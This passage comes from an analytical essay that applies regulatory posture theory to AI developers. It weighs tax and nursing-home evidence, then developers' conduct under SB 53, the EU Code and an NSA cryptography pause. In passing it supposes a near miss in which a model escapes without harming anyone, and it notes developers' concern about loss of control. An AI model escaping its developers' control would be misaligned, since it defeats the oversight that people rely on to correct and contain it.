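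Braithwaite and colleagues think the investors were less dismissive because they had experienced the tax office's power first-hand. This is plausible, since it is hard to treat an authority as irrelevant when it is demanding several years' back tax. But they compared different people at one time, and nobody had measured the investors' postures before the bills arrived. They assume that the investors were initially at least as dismissive as everyone else. The tax office also sent the invitations to the investor survey, and 43 per cent of those it contacted took part, so the most dismissive investors may not have responded.

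In both groups, resistance was closely associated with believing that the tax office was unfair. Among the investors, resistance and perceived fairness correlated at −.67, and the full set of attitudes accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in resistance but only 21 per cent of the variation in dismissiveness. These figures are far larger than the correlations with conduct, but they relate opinions of the tax office that the same person gave in the same questionnaire, and someone who is angry with the office will probably mark it down on every question.

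The researchers were surprised to find that, with the other attitudes held constant, people who thought the office was fair were more dismissive of it. Braithwaite and colleagues suggest that dismissive people may mistake fairness for weakness, or that investors saw the office's courtesy as a pretence and were outraged by it. The second explanation does not fit very well, because the same pattern appeared among taxpayers who had never had a dispute.

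The larger positive association between perceived fairness and dismissiveness may arise because the analysis compares people who are equally resistant. The simple correlation was only .05 among investors and slightly negative in the other group. If two people are equally hostile to the tax office and one of them thinks it treats people fairly, his hostility must come from something else, and an obvious candidate is doubt about the office's right to tax him. The result therefore doesn't show that fair treatment makes people dismissive.

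### Does fair treatment reduce defiance?

Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, used two longitudinal surveys, one of tax offenders and one of people who had recently dealt with the police. Each survey questioned the same people more than once, which is necessary to find out whether fairness changes them. Murphy found that procedural justice, meaning fairness in how an authority reaches and carries out its decisions (for instance, whether it listens and treats people with respect), reduced resistance over time but did not reduce dismissive defiance.

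This agrees with Valerie Braithwaite's earlier research. *Regulating Aged Care* reports her finding that resistant people complied better afterwards if they felt fairly treated or felt that the authority trusted them. Neither effect appeared among dismissive people. The book concludes that regulators often have little choice but to incapacitate disengaged firms, and sometimes game players, by making further breaches impossible.

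Murphy's results on compliance cast some doubt on that conclusion. She found that the effect of fairness on compliance did not depend on how resistant or dismissive a person was. Fair treatment went with better self-reported compliance among highly dismissive people about as much as among others. It also lowered resistance, which in turn went with better compliance. But it did not lower dismissiveness, so if fairness does improve the conduct of dismissive people, it must do so in some other way.

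The disagreement is partly about what fair treatment should achieve. Braithwaite's and Murphy's evidence both suggest that it probably won't win a dismissive firm's respect, but a regulator who only wants the firm to file its reports still has some reason to be fair. Murphy's null result doesn't prove that fairness works equally well on everyone, because her samples could have missed a small difference. But it is a reason to hesitate before assuming that dismissive firms respond only to force, especially since fairness requires so little of a regulator.

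### Evidence from businesses

Most of this evidence concerns individuals and may not carry over to large companies. The nursing home research comes closest to the case of a large company, because the directors were answering for organisations and inspectors judged the results. But most of the homes were small, so one person's attitude could affect the whole organisation.

Tan and Braithwaite tested the framework on small-business taxpayers in New Zealand and found that those who saw the tax authority as fair and trustworthy generally felt closer to it. They also concluded that the authority could ease resistance by improving people's knowledge of tax. This is useful because some complaints about a rule come from misunderstanding it. They thought game playing and disengagement were hard to manage, and advised authorities to treat people fairly before either develops.

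Outside this circle of researchers, May (2004), in *Compliance Motivations*, studied why American homebuilders followed building codes. He distinguished a sense of obligation from fear of what would happen if inspectors found violations, and found that obligation was important. This supports the general idea behind commitment, that fear is not the only reason firms comply. The study did not test the five postures, though, and a builder's sense of duty to follow the code is not quite the same as his attitude to the building inspector.

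Most of the research on postures themselves comes from one group of colleagues. Murphy co-wrote the study of the scheme investors, Valerie Braithwaite co-wrote the New Zealand paper, and she and John Braithwaite worked on the nursing home research. Shared methods make the results easier to compare, but any fault in the questions would recur across the studies. A study by an independent team would add more than another survey of taxpayers if it measured managers' postures first and then had inspectors judge the managers' firms without knowing the scores.

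### Consent and obedience

Valerie Braithwaite says that postures measure how far people consent to being regulated. She never meant them as a proxy for obedience, she says, so she does not regard their weak correlations with compliance as a failure.

The scheme investors are an example of obedience without consent. In April 2001 the tax office offered to cut the interest rate to 5.86 per cent for those who settled, but most refused. In February 2002 it made a final offer that dropped interest and penalties, allowed investors to deduct the cash they had actually spent, and gave them two years to pay. The offer halved most debts, and anyone who declined it would face full penalties and interest. The courts then ruled for the tax office in two cases, and 87 per cent of investors settled.

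The investors had formally become compliant, but Braithwaite and colleagues report that they did not think they had done anything wrong. A tax barrister told the researchers that when clients say they are honest men, he replies that he hopes they will be from now on. The researchers doubted that any dutifulness the investors showed during the dispute would last once the office stopped watching them.

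The reply is reasonable, but it limits how a regulator can use the theory. If postures measure consent, a developer's attitude, friendly or hostile, is not evidence of whether its models are safe, its incident reports are complete or it has committed a breach. Murphy's surveys and the nursing home findings on resisters still give some support to Braithwaite and Job's claim that postures help to predict how a party will respond to the regulator's next move. The support is stronger for resistance than for game playing, which the 1994 inspections did not cover and which a well-advised company has the most reason to hide.

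## Whose posture a company has, and toward which authority

The questionnaires on postures asked people about themselves, and Valerie Braithwaite explains their answers partly by self-respect, which a company does not have. Anyone who attributes a posture to a developer therefore assumes that the company has a fairly stable stance toward an authority, that some person or document can express that stance, and that it guides what the company does. If all three assumptions hold, a regulator who learns the stance has some idea of what the company will do next.

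### Does a company have one stance?

It is fairly easy to say whose posture a nursing home had, because one director of nursing usually dealt with the inspectors. But in their study of fairness, Makkai and Braithwaite report that 103 of 341 homes changed their chief executive between two inspections, which were mostly 18 to 20 months apart. If a home's posture was simply its director's, about 30 per cent of the homes could have changed posture in that time.

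People in the same nursing home could also hold different postures. Braithwaite and colleagues describe American homes in which managers mostly capitulated, the nurses who coded residents' conditions specialised in game playing, and many of the aides were disengaged. An administrator who ignored the inspectors would almost certainly lose her job, but an aide could ignore them and keep hers. Braithwaite and colleagues attribute the aides' attitude to poverty, racism and never having had a say. Owners and directors of nursing differed too. One director complained that everything came down to money, and another, who worked for a similar owner, often paid for residents' services out of her own pocket.

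Averaging these attitudes would not help an inspector much. Even with a committed administrator, the records are false if disengaged aides record care they never gave.

AI developers' stances can also change quickly, so a regulator relying on a company's past promise may be out of date within three years. *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if the risks grew too high. In February 2026 the company narrowed the promise to delaying development if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

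### Who can express it?

Braithwaite and colleagues note that resistant managers changed very quickly in the American chains that taped inspectors' meetings. An inspector could easily mistake the effect of head office's discipline for a change in the managers' own attitudes.

Head office can also set a stance that local managers regret. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) covers 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. One "corporate raider" ran two of the mills, and both were confrontational toward their neighbours. The environmental manager at one of them admitted that the mill had done a horrible job of public relations, and described the corporate philosophy as "come in and take what you can get". A researcher who asked only about the manager's own attitude would have misjudged how the mill was likely to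 treat its neighbours.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The reports may have been accurate, but readers could not learn from them what their lead author thought of the company, at least by the time he left.

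Employees may also have reasons to keep quiet. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes an earlier departure from OpenAI. Afterward, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI denied suppressing research. The dispute was about economic research rather than a regulator, so the parallel with the nursing home chains is loose.

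### Does it guide what the company does?

Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, tested whether nursing homes complied more when their chief executives expected greater losses from violations. They compared the beliefs of 410 executives with their homes' compliance, both as the executives reported it and as officials recorded it. Neither the expected loss from all the available sanctions nor the certainty or severity of punishment explained compliance, although executives who thought detection more likely ran somewhat more compliant homes. Deterrence worked no better on executives who owned their nursing homes or on those who ran them for profit.

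Executives' emotions seem to have mattered more. In the follow-up study, Makkai and Braithwaite found that managers' guilt predicted how well their homes later complied. The threat of sanctions improved compliance under unemotional managers and worsened it under highly emotional ones, a difference that the 1991 study had not found. This supports the third premise for small organisations, where one person's reaction can easily determine how the organisation behaves.

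The pulp mills were larger, and the researchers tried to classify the management of each mill as a whole. They rated how actively managers looked for environmental information, how they responded to regulators, customers, neighbours and activists, and how far they had built environmental control into routines such as training and self-audits. The three researchers could not agree on a single numerical score, so they sorted the mills into five types: Environmental Laggards, Reluctant Compliers, Committed Compliers, Environmental Strategists and True Believers. No mill in the sample qualified as an Environmental Laggard. The table gives average water pollution for the other four types in 1998–99.

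| Management type | Organic pollution (kg a day) | Suspended solids (kg a day) | Chlorinated compounds (kg per ton of pulp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Believer | 1,288 | 4,510 | 0.44 |
| Environmental Strategist | 2,304 | 3,439 | 0.46 |
| Committed Complier | 3,607 | 6,155 | 0.57 |
| Reluctant Complier | 4,726 | 7,212 | not given |

Management type correlated at 0.76 with control of organic pollution, so it could account for about 58 per cent of the variation. The article gives inconsistent correlations for suspended solids and chlorinated compounds, 0.66 and 0.57 in one place and 0.55 and 0.66 in another. The country or state that regulated a mill was a much weaker predictor. Mills generally complied with their permits everywhere, and they differed as much within jurisdictions as between them.

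These correlations are far higher than the 0.17 between game playing and tax avoidance, but they are less certain. The figure for organic pollution comes from only 12 mills, so the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.33 to 0.93. The bottom row of the table represents a single mill, and its figures are estimates of what it would have discharged if it had used only the cleaner of its two production processes. The researchers classified the mills before analysing the pollution data, which is a strength, but they had chosen some mills for their good or poor reputations, so they already knew something about them.

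Money may also explain part of the result. Mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have more ambitious management later, and profits also paid for cleaner equipment. But two mills that struggled financially throughout the decade were still True Believers with good pollution records, so money was not the whole explanation. The sample was too small for a regression that might have separated the effects of money and management.

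The ratings covered both what managers thought and what they had done. A mill that trains its staff to prevent spills will probably have fewer spills, whatever its managers think of the regulator. The study is therefore better evidence that management affects conduct than that posture does.

### Divided opinion inside AI developers

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure on them, though he did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build frontier AI systems. According to Huxiu, Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI did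 not really understand the risk, while Anthropic understood it better but could not leave the race.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon left the company and Hubinger stayed, although they largely agreed about the risk.

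*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

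People who resign in public or talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, so these accounts do not show how common such doubts are, but they do show that some people who work on safety and on training models have them. The divisions are also not a reaction to the new state laws. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes a similar episode more than a year before California passed SB 53, when the departing executive Jan Leike criticised OpenAI, and the company's leaders publicly reaffirmed their commitment to safety.

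These people also control different things. Chief executives decide when to train and release models. In public, at least, they have taken the risks seriously. Sam Altman, for example, called a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits the most important thing the company had published in a while. Safety staff run many of the tests and are likely to be among the first to learn of an incident. Product teams work to launch dates. The main public evidence about the pressure they create comes from Robinson, who was not describing the teams' attitude to any regulator. Policy staff and lawyers answer the authorities' letters and help decide whether an incident is legally reportable, so a regulator may know their attitude best and know very little about the engineers' attitude.

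Investors limit what the others can do, though they may never meet a safety regulator. One pulp mill spent $1 billion on new facilities and began making chlorine-free pulp, then partly retreated as its losses grew. Anthropic has gone public, and OpenAI was preparing to do so in September. Shareholders with no particular opinion of the regulator could still put similar pressure on a developer that delays a profitable model.

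A company's stance can differ from the attitudes of most of its executives. Suppose three executives are deciding whether to give a regulator details of an incident that the law does not require them to disclose. They agree to do so only if the incident was serious and the regulator would keep the details confidential. The first executive believes both. The second thinks the incident was serious but expects a leak, and the third trusts the regulator but thinks the incident was trivial. A majority thinks the incident was serious and a majority trusts the regulator, yet they vote two to one against disclosure. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. A survey of the executives' attitudes would suggest that the company is cooperative, even though it withheld the details.

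### The risk, the rule and the authority

Most of what AI company staff have said in public is about the risk from AI, but a posture is an attitude to an authority. A company's attitude to an authority can easily be at odds with its view of the risk, and its attitude to a particular rule can differ from both. A developer might fear catastrophe and still think that a state office is too ignorant to supervise it. Another might regard talk of catastrophe as science fiction but file every report on time because it wants no trouble.

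Altman praised the proposal for industry-wide limits in the same month that California's Attorney General accused OpenAI of withholding details of incidents. A chief executive can sincerely want limits on the whole industry while the company's lawyers fight one official's demand for documents. The lawyers may object to the demand, or they may just be cautious about litigation.

Makkai and Braithwaite's fairness study shows why a survey should ask about these things separately. Nursing home directors could accept what inspectors had found and still doubt that the system would correct a mistake. After the first inspection, directors agreed with the inspectors' ratings on an average of 28.5 of 31 standards. After the second, only 30 per cent thought it would be easy to get a complaint heard if inspectors treated them unfairly, and about half had no opinion. Few had ever appealed. Answers about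 the accuracy of the ratings also did not group statistically with answers about other aspects of fairness.

Companies also take different attitudes toward authorities that enforce similar rules. An official at an American pulp company told Kagan and colleagues that if a mill kept releasing chlorine, the state agency would ask what was going on and, by the third release, order it to fix the problem. The federal agency, the official said, would wait until the releases were serious enough to justify a million-dollar fine. The official plainly trusted the state agency more. An AI developer could likewise be on good terms with California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, while fighting the Attorney General in court.

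### Making the claim testable

No published study seems to measure AI developers' motivational postures. Applying the theory to them therefore extends research on taxpayers and nursing homes. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, considers the possibility that companies will tick boxes and game the rules, but does not measure how often they do.

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) draws on interviews about why companies take responsible AI seriously. Interviewees had mixed views on whether more regulation was desirable. Some companies did more than the law required because they expected stricter rules later, or because they wanted to persuade regulators that self-regulation was enough. A company with the second motive might look committed in a survey that covered only safety practices, even though it is trying to keep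 the authority at a distance.

A claim about posture is easier to test if it specifies the part of the firm, the authority, the rule and the date. An example would be the claim that, in March 2027, the lawyers who handle incident reports at a certain developer are capitulating to New York's new AI office over the 72-hour deadline. The office could test this by clarifying that the deadline covers a kind of incident the lawyers had been leaving out. If the claim is right, they will report the next such incident on time, rather than look for another gap or start volunteering near misses. The claim doesn't cover the safety team, the lawyers' posture toward the California authorities, or what will happen once the developer hires a new general counsel.

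A regulator has to deal with the whole company, and the company pays any fine, so it is reasonable to use "a company's posture" as shorthand for the posture of whoever controls its response to a given authority. "OpenAI resists the Attorney General" would then be a claim about the people who decided how to answer the subpoenas, and the fears of its researchers would not refute it. The shorthand fails when nobody is clearly in control. If a developer reports incidents promptly when its safety team handles them but late when its lawyers do, the regulator is dealing with two postures and should record both.

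## Commitment and capitulation among AI developers

Committed and capitulating developers will both publish a safety framework and report incidents on time, so to tell them apart a regulator has to look at what they do where the law leaves them a choice. A committed developer should sometimes do more than the law requires, volunteer bad news to the regulator, and support rules that will bind it. A capitulating developer does only what the law requires, and less when nobody is watching.

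SB 53 leaves developers many choices, partly because California's legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. They also let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used only inside the company, as long as the Office of Emergency Services gets a confidential summary. The table lists some of the law's duties alongside steps a committed developer might add.

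| Subject | What SB 53 requires | What a committed developer might add |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether an outside evaluator took part | Hire one and publish the findings |
| Models used only inside the company | Give the state a confidential summary of the risk assessment | Publish the assessment, with redactions |
| Incidents | Report those that meet the legal definition | Report near misses too |
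| Release of a risky model | Publish a framework and account for following it | Promise not to release a model above a stated level of risk, and let an outsider check |

None of these additions proves commitment by itself. A company may publish more than it must only to impress customers. Volunteering bad news is better evidence, because it gives the regulator a reason to ask difficult questions. Support for a bill is harder to interpret, since the company is addressing legislators rather than the regulator and has not yet had to comply with anything.

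### Anthropic and two California bills

In July 2024, Anthropic told legislators that it would support SB 1047, the stricter California bill, if they amended it. *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists the main requests. Its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, is a non-profit whose affiliated Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. Anthropic wanted to abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, drop identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of cloud computing, and remove references to perjury and criminal penalties. It also wanted civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

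Legislators accepted many of these changes. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It welcomed the duty to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, with the details left to each developer. It still disliked the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors, the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, and the short deadlines for reporting incidents.

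Anthropic's posture toward California's legislators in the summer of 2024 looks like resistance with some commitment. It accepted that the state could regulate it but argued about how, and most of its objections concerned the state's power to step in early. The strongest rival reading is that Anthropic was committed all along. Valerie Braithwaite wants regulated people to be close enough to an authority to tell it what is going wrong, and a developer that knows the technology can do that without opposing anyone. A less generous reading is that Anthropic weakened the bill and then took credit for a lukewarm endorsement.

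Anthropic took a much clearer position on SB 53, endorsing the bill on 8 September 2025. KQED described it as the first large AI company to do so. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public position from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, while TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed the bill. Anthropic (2025) also went beyond the bill, asking that developers give more detail about their tests and that regulators have the power to update the rules as the technology changed.

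Those requests are the best evidence that Anthropic was committed to California's project in September 2025, because a company that only wanted to avoid trouble would have stopped at the endorsement. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic also predicted that prescriptive rules might make more sense in two or three years, once developers knew which safety practices worked. In June 2026, 22 months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stricter rules. This roughly matched the company's own timetable, though by then it could also afford stricter rules more easily.

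### A bar that firms already clear

The main reason to doubt how much Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 reveals is that, by the company's own account, the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. CSIS similarly concluded that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice passed, while more demanding ones failed or lost their strictest provisions. New York's legislators, for example, dropped a duty not to release high-risk models.

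When a regulator requires only what a firm already does, the firm complies whatever its posture. An inspector can tell a committed firm from a capitulating one only by measuring how far it exceeds the requirements, and SB 53 gives California little reason to measure anything above the minimum.

The frameworks that developers publish under SB 53 should help distinguish commitment from capitulation, since each company writes its own. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan, on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of the AI system, and explains how the company would reduce these risks and respond to an incident. Publishing early is a small sign of willingness. But SB 53 already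 covers all of these risks, so the plan's list of subjects does not show that Anthropic is going beyond the statute.

Comparing the subjects covered will probably not separate other developers' frameworks either, because the law prescribes most of them. The depth of the testing and the firmness of the promises are more informative. CSIS cites three outside assessments of developers' voluntary practices, which came before the law or alongside it:

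- Project Midas graded companies on the commitments they made in Seoul. Anthropic received a B−, and other leading developers received a C or worse.
- SaferAI rated the risk management of companies that had published frameworks. The best scored 34 per cent.
- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

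Anthropic was therefore ahead of its rivals on one of these measures, though the SaferAI score suggests that even the best company still needed to improve a great deal. The Future of Life Institute found that four of the seven firms did not report the kind of testing that a serious risk assessment would need, which qualifies the claim that the laws merely copied industry practice. If any of the four is large enough for SB 53 to cover it, that firm will have to change its practice to comply, and how it does so will give some evidence of its posture. The law provides the least evidence about the firms that were already doing the most.

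### Signing the European Code

The European Union's Code of Practice offers a slightly better test, because signing is voluntary and the Code goes further than the AI Act on outside evaluation. The Act lets developers evaluate their own models, but signatories to the Code must bring in outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. CSIS reports that industry representatives complained that this requirement exceeded the Act.

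By August 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. That chapter matters most to a regulator interested in catastrophic risk, so signing the whole Code does not necessarily show a greater commitment to safety than xAI's partial signature.

Google and OpenAI had tried to soften the Act itself. According to an earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind lobbied in 2022 and 2023 against classifying general-purpose models as "high-risk", and OpenAI argued in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. A firm that fights a rule, loses part of the argument and then signs up appears to be capitulating. The duties applied to both companies whether or not they signed, and signing gave them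 a recognised way to show compliance. But both may have objected to the means rather than the aim. Nursing home managers who resisted at first often became cooperative after winning a few arguments, and developers may have done the same.

How developers use the Code's two exceptions to its outside evaluation requirement could help the European regulator distinguish commitment from capitulation. A capitulating developer will skip outside evaluation whenever an exception applies, while a committed one will sometimes bring in evaluators anyway, particularly when it is unsure whether its new model resembles the old one.

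Developers have also kept trying to influence the content of the rules. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported in September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to address cybersecurity risks. The companies said this could avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". Both may share the regulator's goal, but they want to write much of the standard themselves.

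### The proposals of summer 2026

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory outside audits of models above a threshold of computing power. According to Coin Insider, the audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and Amodei said government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails. He modeled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

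OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 1 July with an article in the *Financial Times*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to nations and companies that follow the rules.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of the year. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown in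 development if it found major risks.

Hassabis's rivals were unusually positive about the plan. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk "a good starting point" and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark "excellent". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that within three days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template.

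This praise is weak evidence of commitment, because it bound nobody and the authority did not exist. The proposals are more useful evidence, since they differ in how much power each chief executive would give an authority over his own company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that Amodei's agency could block a release from its first day, while Hassabis's body would start with voluntary reviews that might later become compulsory. Altman's forum would use access to models and markets as leverage, and his company sells some of those models. Of the three, Amodei's proposal comes closest to accepting an authority that could overrule him.

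OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted the federal government, rather than individual states, to set the rules. A developer can therefore sound committed to a future federal regulator while keeping its distance from the state offices that already have legal powers. In 2025, OpenAI and Google supported federal override of state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed it, so their shared support for national rules may have different implications for California.

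During those five weeks, the US government had twice restricted or delayed frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Avoiding formal regulation no longer meant avoiding government intervention. An executive with no enthusiasm for regulators could easily prefer a published procedure with a 30-day review to an unexpected order, and asking for such a procedure would then be capitulation in advance.

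### Whether support for regulation is self-interest

Critics of these proposals suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. They point first to fixed costs, which are a greater burden on smaller companies. If certification cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 4 per cent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.04 per cent at one with $50 billion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, but most startups and open-source developers do not.

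A large developer can also gain from a law that mirrors what it already does, because the law costs it almost nothing and forces less careful rivals to spend money. Supporting a mild law may also prevent a strict one. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because legislators in New York and Massachusetts moved quickly toward its lighter approach once it had become the benchmark. Anthropic published its own model law while legislators were debating these bills. It was among the lightest of the nine schemes that CSIS compared and the only one without security measures such as protecting a model from theft. An industry-funded regulator would depend on money from the companies it supervised. A developer can also support regulation publicly after opposing it privately. When OpenAI published a set of policy ideas in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an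 advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, had accused the company of using intimidation to undermine that bill while legislators were still debating it.

Anthropic's argument for SB 53 resembles what capitulating American nursing home managers said. They did what inspectors asked as long as other homes faced the same standard. Anthropic wrote that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". In February 2026, Anthropic made its pledge to delay development depend partly on being in the lead, which fits the same pattern.

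Self-interest, however, does not easily explain how the other large companies responded to SB 53. If the bill benefited big developers so much, OpenAI and Meta should have wanted it too, and Google's trade group should not have fought it. A defender of this explanation could plausibly answer that Anthropic had the most to gain because it was already closest to complying and markets itself as the careful company. But that answer depends on Anthropic having invested in safety before the law required it, which a committed company would also have done.

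The charge that regulation entrenches incumbents is also weaker against SB 53 than against the summer's proposals. The law's heavier duties apply only to large developers, so a startup faces little or no burden until it grows. By contrast, compulsory certification for market access could affect a small company as soon as it trained a powerful model.

Commitment does not require a company to act against its interests. A developer that wants to be careful but fears losing to careless rivals has good reason to ask for a common rule. Its self-interest and the regulator's mission then favor the same rule, and nobody can tell from its support which of the two motivates it. This matters to a regulator mainly because the two will eventually diverge.

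### Events that would separate the two postures

The easiest way to distinguish commitment from capitulation would be to relax the legal requirements and see whether developers still meet them. If Congress overrides the state laws, California's Office of Emergency Services will lose its right to incident reports from developers. If a company keeps sending them, including the embarrassing ones, that would be strong evidence of commitment. A company that stops the same week was probably capitulating, though its lawyers might also have advised that voluntary reports would expose it to lawsuits.

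Hiring an auditor is evidence of commitment mostly before the law requires it. Every large developer that wants to comply will hire one when the Illinois requirement begins in 2028. A developer that invites an auditor in during 2027, and gives the auditor access to the models it uses internally, is doing more than the law yet requires. The audits may later show which companies relaxed between inspections, because an auditor who reads a company's internal incident logs can compare them with what the company told the state.

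A near miss shortly before a share sale or an important launch would be a harder test of commitment. SB 53 may not require the developer to report a model's escape that harmed nobody, and reporting it could cost a great deal of money. If the developer reports it anyway, reputation and habit become less convincing explanations for its decision.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos in April 2026 came fairly close to such a test. The model could find and exploit software flaws at scale, and Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of vetted organisations. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision. Both this restriction and the company's delay to training its next model that November were costly and went beyond any legal duty, but they are better evidence of how Anthropic saw the risk than of how it saw any regulator. Restricting the model may also have helped the company's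 reputation with governments and large customers.

### The cryptography request

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. In late 2026, the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, though no published rule required them to. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did.

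*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story that Geo News carried the next day, cites two unnamed sources who said all three had paused. One said Anthropic had held back since October, and both said Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them promptly to the government and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

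The companies' early conduct fits commitment well. They brought the government bad news about the internet's security, apparently without any legal duty to do so, and consulted it about what to disclose. In an interview broadcast on 6 December, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, clearly deferred to the government, saying it had "correctly" decided that it should make such decisions.

The pause is consistent with capitulation. If Reuters' sources are right, the companies did as the NSA asked while publicly endorsing an argument against slowing research. They also had reason to fear refusing. VandeHei likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

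The statement also shows some resistance, since the companies used it to defend the kind of research that the government wanted them to stop. Game playing is also possible. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and a developer could continue much of the same work by calling it safety testing. No public evidence shows that either company did this. Disengagement fits only if one of them ignored the request. VandeHei's uncertainty leaves that possibility open, but the Reuters account contradicts it.

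The companies' omission of a pause is weak evidence for any of these postures. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and the White House then promoted their statement. They may have left the pause out because officials wanted them to, in which case the omission was a form of cooperation.

Based on the evidence from early December 2026, capitulation probably best describes how both companies responded to the NSA's request, though commitment fits almost as well because they had volunteered the findings. Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant findings in AI-assisted code-breaking. Under such a rule, a capitulating developer would ask the agency what "significant" means and send whatever met the definition, while a committed developer would also send partial results that might turn out to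 matter.

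## Resistance, disengagement and game playing among AI developers

Most of the defiance AI developers have publicly shown since 2024 has been resistance, partly because resistance is meant to be noticed. A disengaged company leaves few traces and a game player's paperwork is usually in order, so the evidence for those two postures is thinner and innocent explanations are harder to rule out.

### Opposition to state bills

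A resisting developer says openly what it thinks is wrong with a rule, and usually what it would accept instead. The table shows where five developers stood on three state bills and on federal override of state laws, according to two comparisons the Future of Life Institute published in 2025.

| Developer | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Federal override (2025) |
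|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | No position found | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed through TechNet | Opposed through trade groups | Supported |
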